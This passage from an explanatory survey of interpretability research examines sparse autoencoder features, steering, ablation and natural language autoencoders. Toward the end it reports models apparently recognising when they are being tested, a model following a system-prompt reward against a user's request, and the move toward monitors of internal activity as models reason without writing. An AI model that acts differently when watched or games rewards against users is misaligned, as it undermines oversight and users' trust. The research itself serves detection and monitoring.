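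Inserting a few tokens also raised activation levels. In one Gemma 3 configuration, the average activation was 417 on unedited texts, 550 after the insertions and 558 on reasoning texts, so the insertions seem to close nearly the whole gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144. By that measure the insertions closed only about a third of the gap, which suggests that a few very strong activations dominate the averages.

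In the same configuration, putting the tokens at the start of the text was the most effective method for about 70% of the features. Models often behave unusually there, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the opening. Inserting three unrelated tokens in the same place would show how much.

Even a large response shows only that the words are enough to raise the activation. A feature could respond to "wait" in any text but respond much more when the model is reconsidering a step. Detecting that would require the other half of the crossed design, which changes the reasoning and keeps the words the same.

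Token concentration, the share of a feature's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens, has the same limitation. Depending on the configuration, between 30% and 78% of candidates had more than half their activation on their top 30 tokens, which strongly suggests that they depend on particular words. But a feature that fired on "wait" only when the model had found an error would have a concentration of 100%, as would one that fired on every "wait".

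### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues tested the context-dependent features more strictly, examining up to 20 in each configuration. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, read a feature's top tokens and strongest examples and proposed an explanation. It then wrote five texts without reasoning that should activate the feature and five reasoning texts that should not. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if its activation exceeded half the feature's maximum on reasoning text, and a reasoning text counted as a false negative if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds.

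None of the 248 features examined met the criteria for genuine reasoning. Feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B, for example, fired on the "I" in "First, I need to", roughly as strongly in a text about wiping crumbs off a table as in one about solving a problem. It did not fire on a paraphrase that added 2 to 7 to work out how many marbles Olivia had.

Other counterexamples are weaker. In one supposedly non-reasoning text, the narrator works out which board is the bottom piece of a bookshelf and how to line up the side panel. This is arguably deliberate planning, which the researchers' definition includes. Some paraphrases also omit the reasoning they were meant to preserve. For a feature that fired on plans for answering a question, one paraphrase says only that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret what users want.

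Under the stopping rule, a mostly accurate feature could also easily fail. Ten rounds produce up to 50 candidate texts of each kind. If a feature responded correctly to 90% of each kind, and the texts were independent, the search would still collect three false positives and three false negatives about 79% of the time.

This probably does not explain most of the failures. Among 153 features for which the paper reports the length of the search, 75% had enough counterexamples to fail within two rounds, and only three reached the tenth round. A feature that was right 90% of the time would fail within two rounds only about 0.5% of the time, so most of these features were clearly doing much worse than that on the texts Gemini wrote. Since Gemini designed those texts to make the features fail, the results do not measure how often the features would be wrong in ordinary use.

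### Why a sparse code may favour the cue

The same study includes a theorem about why an SAE might learn the cues of reasoning and lose the rest. It represents the part of the model's vector that is related to reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ represents a stable cue, such as the presence of "wait", with strength a. The vector g represents the content of the reasoning, which varies from text to text. It is spread randomly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1, so b sets its overall strength. All the directions are perpendicular and the SAE already has a feature for each, so it only has to choose activations that keep both the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty small. The best choice is to move every activation towards zero by λ/2 and set any smaller than λ/2 to zero.

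Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5, so the reduction is 0.25. The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.75 and survives in every text. If the content is spread over four directions, its typical strength in each is 0.5, and the SAE keeps about 42% of the content's squared length on average. If it is spread over 100 directions, the typical strength is only 0.1. Nearly all of it then falls below the cutoff, and the SAE keeps about 0.2%. In general, the amount kept is at most

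b² × √(2/π) × (1/u) × exp(−u²/2), with u = λ√(k − 1) ÷ 2b

which shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. TopK SAEs have a similar problem because they can use only a fixed number of features at once. With 50 active features and content spread over 10,000 directions, the corresponding bound is about 11%.

The theorem shows that sparsity favours stable components, but not that a stable component must be a word. If the model had one direction that was active whenever it reconsidered a step, whatever the subject or wording, that direction could take the place of v₁ and the SAE would keep it. The experiments have to test whether reasoning has such a component.

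### Conflicting results from steering

Ma and colleagues also steered three features in Gemma 3 12B, the three with the highest d on maths reasoning.

| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues describe these results as minimal changes or slight degradations, which is reasonable for feature 578 but not for the other two. Steering feature 1053 reduced the model's correct answers on GPQA by nearly two-thirds. Guessing would score about 25% on the four-option questions, and steering two of the three features pushed the model below that, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. Galichin and colleagues tried several steering strengths before settling on twice the maximum activation, whereas Ma and colleagues tested only that strength, which may have been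 too high for their model.

Ma and colleagues give these results little weight because they do not think steering can show whether a feature represents reasoning. They cite an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, who raised a model's accuracy on competition maths by inserting "wait" in place of the token that ends its thinking. A feature that merely made the model write "wait" more often might therefore improve its answers. If so, the gains Galichin and colleagues found could come from a cue feature, and the losses in Gemma are not evidence against a reasoning feature.

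There is some evidence of effects beyond the word "wait" itself. The backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found did not directly raise the output scores of "wait" or "but". They also found that adding random noise to the model made it write "wait" more often, though less than their direction did, so a steering experiment should include noise as a control. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) examined features active just before "wait" that made the word more or less likely. Changing these features led to different kinds of reasoning, including starting again, recalling facts and double-checking. These differences would be hard to explain if the features only promoted "wait".

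### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The two studies disagree least about what triggers the features. Galichin and colleagues selected features that were active near certain words, and Ma and colleagues showed that inserting words raises the activations of many candidate features, though often only slightly. Galichin and colleagues have the better evidence about the features' effects, since several of their features improved answers on benchmarks they had not used to select them.

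Neither study settles which concept the 46 features track. Galichin and colleagues showed that the features fire at suitable moments in reasoning text, but did not test whether they also fire on the same words elsewhere. Ma and colleagues gave good reasons to reject the label "reasoning" for most of the features they examined, but narrower labels such as "correcting an error" could still be right for others. Their results also don't rule out that some features respond to a cue and reasoning together, or that reasoning is spread over many features.

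A better test would apply the crossed design to the 46 verified features, with correcting an error as the concept and "wait" as the cue. One set of texts might be:

| | With "wait" | Without "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | "17 × 6 = 112. Wait, that should be 102." | "17 × 6 = 112. That should be 102." |
| No correction | "17 × 6 = 102. Wait for the next question." | "17 × 6 = 102. Go to the next question." |

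As with the apology texts, the researchers would need many such sets in varied wording. A word detector would fire only in the left column, and an error-correction feature only in the top row. A feature that requires both the word and error correction, which neither study has ruled out, would fire only in the top left. Training a simple classifier on all 46 activations together would show whether the features carry the information as a group.

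The researchers could test the effects by steering each feature while preventing the model from writing any of the ten words. If accuracy still rose, the feature would be doing more than prompting those words. They could also insert the words into an unsteered model's working as often as the steered model wrote them. If that produced the same gain, the words alone would be enough to explain it.

Wang and colleagues' result with a standard SAE favours the cue explanation, since the SAE's features detected under 5% of changes of plan once words such as "wait" were gone. But they did not test these 46 features.

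## Evidence from the feature's effects and from other methods

Steering with a "reasoning" feature can improve a model's answers even if the feature activates only on the word "wait". The effects of steering don't establish what any feature detects, because an SAE's encoder determines when the feature activates and its decoder determines what the feature contributes.

Suppose a feature turns on at "sorry" and makes "for" more likely as the next token. The label "the word 'sorry'" correctly describes its trigger, and "predicts 'for'" correctly describes its effect. Evidence about effects can't refute a label that describes only a trigger, but it is essential for supporting a label that implies a role, such as "the model's apology feature".

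A feature's effects can also help a little in choosing between two trigger labels, such as "apology" and "the word 'sorry'". If the feature makes "forgive" and "regret" more likely, "apology" becomes more plausible. But when most uses of "sorry" are in apologies, a feature for the word alone would also help predict the language of apologies.

### Removing a feature

Ablation means switching a feature off inside the running model and observing how the output changes. With f_i as the activation and d_i as the direction, the researcher replaces the vector x with

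x′ = x − f_i d_i

If the feature has the role its label implies, changing the feature's activation should change the outputs that depend on that role and leave others mostly unchanged.

The baseline for measuring a feature's effect matters because an SAE reconstructs vectors imperfectly. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares the reconstruction with the feature to the reconstruction without it. Suppose the logit for "for" is 12.0 with the original vector, 11.2 with the full reconstruction and 10.9 with the feature removed from the reconstruction. The feature's effect is the difference between the two reconstructions, −0.3. Comparing 10.9 with the original 12.0 would give −1.1, of which −0.8 comes from the SAE's reconstruction error.

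Removing any sizeable vector may disturb the model, so ablation also needs a control. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* tests features whose directions point towards a coherent group of output tokens. For each one, the researchers also removed a control feature of matching size that was active in the same layer at the same token but had no such group. Across 16 sets of tests on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing the coherent feature changed the logit of its top token more in 88–100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

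This test is fairly easy to pass. The researchers picked the features because their directions favour particular tokens, so removing a feature should change its top token's logit unless later layers undo the effect. They also used the prompt that activated each feature most strongly, so the results provide little evidence about weaker activations.

A small effect is harder to interpret. If two features both carry the information that a text is an apology, removing only one may change nothing. A feature may also affect something the researcher didn't measure, such as which earlier tokens receive attention.

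### Steering and the Golden Gate Bridge

Steering instead raises a feature's activation or sets it to a chosen value. In the best-known case, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues held Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The researchers had labelled the feature from texts on which it was active, then steered it in a conversation where it was inactive, so the result added evidence beyond the activating windows.

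Their work on a code error feature is a better example of how to test a label, because they examined what activates the feature separately from how it affects the model's output. The feature fired on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. It also fired on division by zero, so "typos in code" was too narrow a label. When the researchers raised the feature's activation on correct code, the model predicted an error message that the code would not produce. When they set the activation far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

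The main weakness of such experiments is that they steer so strongly. If a feature never exceeds 8 in ordinary text, holding it at 80 puts the model in a state that doesn't appear in any activating window. The Golden Gate experiment shows that the direction can make the model talk about the bridge, but it doesn't show what an activation of 3 does.

Strong steering can also produce a false success. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) looked for features that make a model express particular emotions. They steered each candidate feature and had five language models choose, from a fixed list, the emotion the resulting text expressed. They calculated that judges answering at random would pass a feature only about once in a thousand times.

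That calculation doesn't account for errors the judges share. Suppose a researcher steers a randomly chosen feature so hard that the text becomes incoherent. Judges could easily choose "confusion" from the list of emotions to describe that text, and the feature could then pass as a "confusion" feature. Having five judges would help little, since all five read the same text and can make the same mistake. Random features steered equally hard are therefore a more useful baseline than judges who answer at random.

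Comparing steering effects also requires a common measure of steering strength. Presa and de Oliveira used steering coefficients of 8 to 14 in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma, and attribute the gap mainly to the two SAEs' different conventions for the length of a feature's direction. But their formula divides by that length, so the coefficient is already the length of the added vector in both models. A more probable explanation is that Gemma's internal vectors are much longer. Expressing the added vector's length as a fraction of the length of the vector it modifies would make such experiments easier to compare.

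*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly for controls. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, it found brain regions that appeared to respond to emotion. The paper points out that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, and argues that researchers should test each finding against an explicit alternative. For a steered "apology" feature, one alternative is that any vector of the same length would make the model equally apologetic.

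### Reading a direction against the vocabulary

A cheaper method needs no text at all. The model has an output vector u_v for each token v in its vocabulary, and vocabulary projection compares each of these with the feature's direction:

score(v) = d_i · u_v

The highest-scoring tokens are those whose logits the feature would raise most if its contribution went straight to the output. Dashboards list them as positive logits. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, they include "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest".

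Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) use this projection in *Enhancing automated interpretability with output-centric feature descriptions* to improve the labels that language models write. They also tried the equivalent comparison between the encoder and the model's input vectors, but dropped it because it scored worse.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* compares features with both input and output tokens, and its results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that an output-only label would miss a lot. In the first layers, where features mostly detect tokens, many have a coherent list of input tokens but almost none have a coherent list of output tokens. By the last layer, where features mostly predict tokens, the pattern is reversed, and over half have a coherent output list.

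The paper also criticises labels based on activating text as correlational, because they summarise what appears together and can't show what would change if the feature were off. This objection is fair, but it applies only to labels that imply the feature has a causal role.

The paper's definition of a coherent list favors forms of the same word over words related in meaning. A list passes only if its top ten tokens are spelled alike, have similar vectors, and belong to a distribution concentrated on a few tokens. A list such as "sorry", "regret" and "forgive" does badly on spelling, though it would be better evidence for a concept than "perfect", "perfection" and "perfectly", which do well. About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models passed on the output side. That figure depends on cutoffs the researchers set at the median of one layer, so the remaining features are not necessarily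 meaningless.

Projection also leaves out what later layers do with the feature. The Jacobian lens, a newer method for reading concepts from intermediate layers, is meant to account for this. A Jacobian describes how small changes in one vector alter another, and the lens averages Jacobians over many token positions. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and that an improved version works better mostly because it discards them.

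### Features that do different things in different texts

An average effect can mislead even when every individual measurement is right. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. They studied two groups of features, using three kinds of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

Value-like features carry stable information. The researchers found them with questions such as "Which country is Paris in?" Pointer-like features support an operation whose result depends on the prompt. In one task, the prompt contains the random words "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged" and later repeats the first five. The model then has to supply "enlarged".

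Few features in either group had one consistent effect. The effects of value-like features more often followed a pattern, but usually one with several dimensions. The effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered across the vocabulary.

A copying feature should affect different tokens in different prompts. Suppose that removing it lowers the logit of the right answer by 2 in each of 100 prompts, all with different answers, and changes nothing else. Averaged over the prompts, each answer's logit falls by only 0.02, even though the feature matters in every prompt. Vocabulary projection would have the same problem, because it gives a feature one fixed list of tokens.

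The contrast between the groups is less well supported than the finding that single, consistent effects are rare, because Hoang and colleagues selected the groups by different procedures and found only 4 to 78 pointer-like features per task and SAE, compared with thousands of value-like ones. Still, inconsistent steering is weak evidence against a trigger label, because a feature can fire reliably on apologies and affect the output differently in a letter, a joke and a court transcript.

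### Do separately trained SAEs find the same features?

If a second SAE, trained from a different random start, contains the same feature, the feature is less likely to be an accident of one training run. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measure this agreement by pairing the features of two SAEs one to one, in whichever way makes the average similarity highest:

agreement = (1/n) Σ |cos(a_i, b_i)|

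Here a_i and b_i are the directions in pair i, and n is the number of pairs. If three pairs have similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the agreement is 0.75.

Earlier work found that as few as 30% of features overlapped between standard SAEs. Song and colleagues report an agreement of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on a language model's vectors, and argue that good design choices can make features consistent. Pairs of features with closer directions also tended to get more similar labels.

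The average doesn't show how many features are stable. An average agreement of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, or that three-quarters of pairs match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.20. A researcher interested in one feature therefore needs the similarity score for that feature.

Song and colleagues also tested artificial data with 16 known directions in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 for recovering these directions and standard SAEs 0.63. With so few dimensions, random directions would score roughly 0.6, so the standard SAEs may have done little better than chance. The score of 0.80 for real models is much further above chance, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

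Comparing SAEs of different sizes is harder because a feature in a smaller SAE tends to split into several in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. If every increase in size replaced general features with narrower ones, there would be no reason to treat the features at any one size as the right units.

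*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes that there is a fixed set of basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. By analogy, a small vocabulary could save space with a single word for "tree beside a sidewalk", but that word would not describe a tree in a field. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" cover more situations, so an efficient vocabulary will tend to include them. The theory predicts that general features that disappear as an SAE grows will return once it is large enough to hold both the general and the specific ones.

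Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% had matches in all five larger sizes. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding directions. But in some hierarchies, general features disappeared and returned.

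This is more stability than most researchers expected, but it mainly concerns common features. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or roughly 2% of the largest SAE. Both models in the study were embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the result may not apply to features that a language model computes token by token.

Agreement between SAEs is weak evidence for a label because the SAEs share a training objective and often the same text. If "sorry" is a stable and frequent cue, two SAEs may both learn a feature for the word, and a reader may label both features "apology".

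Results agree less when the methods differ more. For 82% of the Claude 3 Sonnet features that Templeton and colleagues sampled, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They took this as a sign that SAEs find something neurons don't show. Cammarata holds that a network's own neurons are the right units and that researchers misread the classic evidence against them. Agreement among SAEs can't settle that dispute, because they could all agree and still divide the model's activity in the wrong places.

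### Describing one activation in words

Natural language autoencoders describe the model's whole vector at one token in ordinary prose, without choosing a unit or collecting windows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026).

The system consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the vector in place of one token's usual input and writes a description of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training makes this error small:

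L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the vector, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The verbalizer first learns to imitate summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to a token. At that stage, the reconstructions account for 30–40% of the variance in the vectors. Further training raises this to 60–80%.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two models could develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions were only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

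Five other tests used vectors that should contain known information. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The descriptions also generally agreed with the SAE features active at the same token, but this is a lenient check because SAE labels tend to be broad and the descriptions are specific.

Other checks tested effects on the model's output. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two results. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

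The edited text contained "mouse", so the steering might have just promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Steering based on a description with "reward" changed to "penalty" produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

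The descriptions contain many false details, and training did not reduce them. One described a passage about Korean historical records as citing a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more often right when they concerned general themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

False claims about what the model suspects are harder to catch than false claims about the text, which are easy to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this by counting descriptions in which the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. These descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and steering the model towards or away from that recognition changed their number as expected. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic never increased the number, though several of the decreases were small enough to be due to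 chance.

The rewritten prompts come closest to a controlled construct test, because the task stays the same while the signs that it is an evaluation change. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations. Both were about designing evaluations, so the subject of the text evidently served as a cue.

Similarly, a verbalizer that detects "sorry" in a vector could output "the speaker is apologising" because that is usually true, even if the vector does not distinguish apologies from condolences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer may infer more than the vector contains. Its explanations therefore need matched negatives as much as SAE features do. Running the method on every token is also impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

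In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Natural language autoencoders could help with this monitoring even if they get names and quotations wrong, as long as they capture the general theme and someone checks what they flag.
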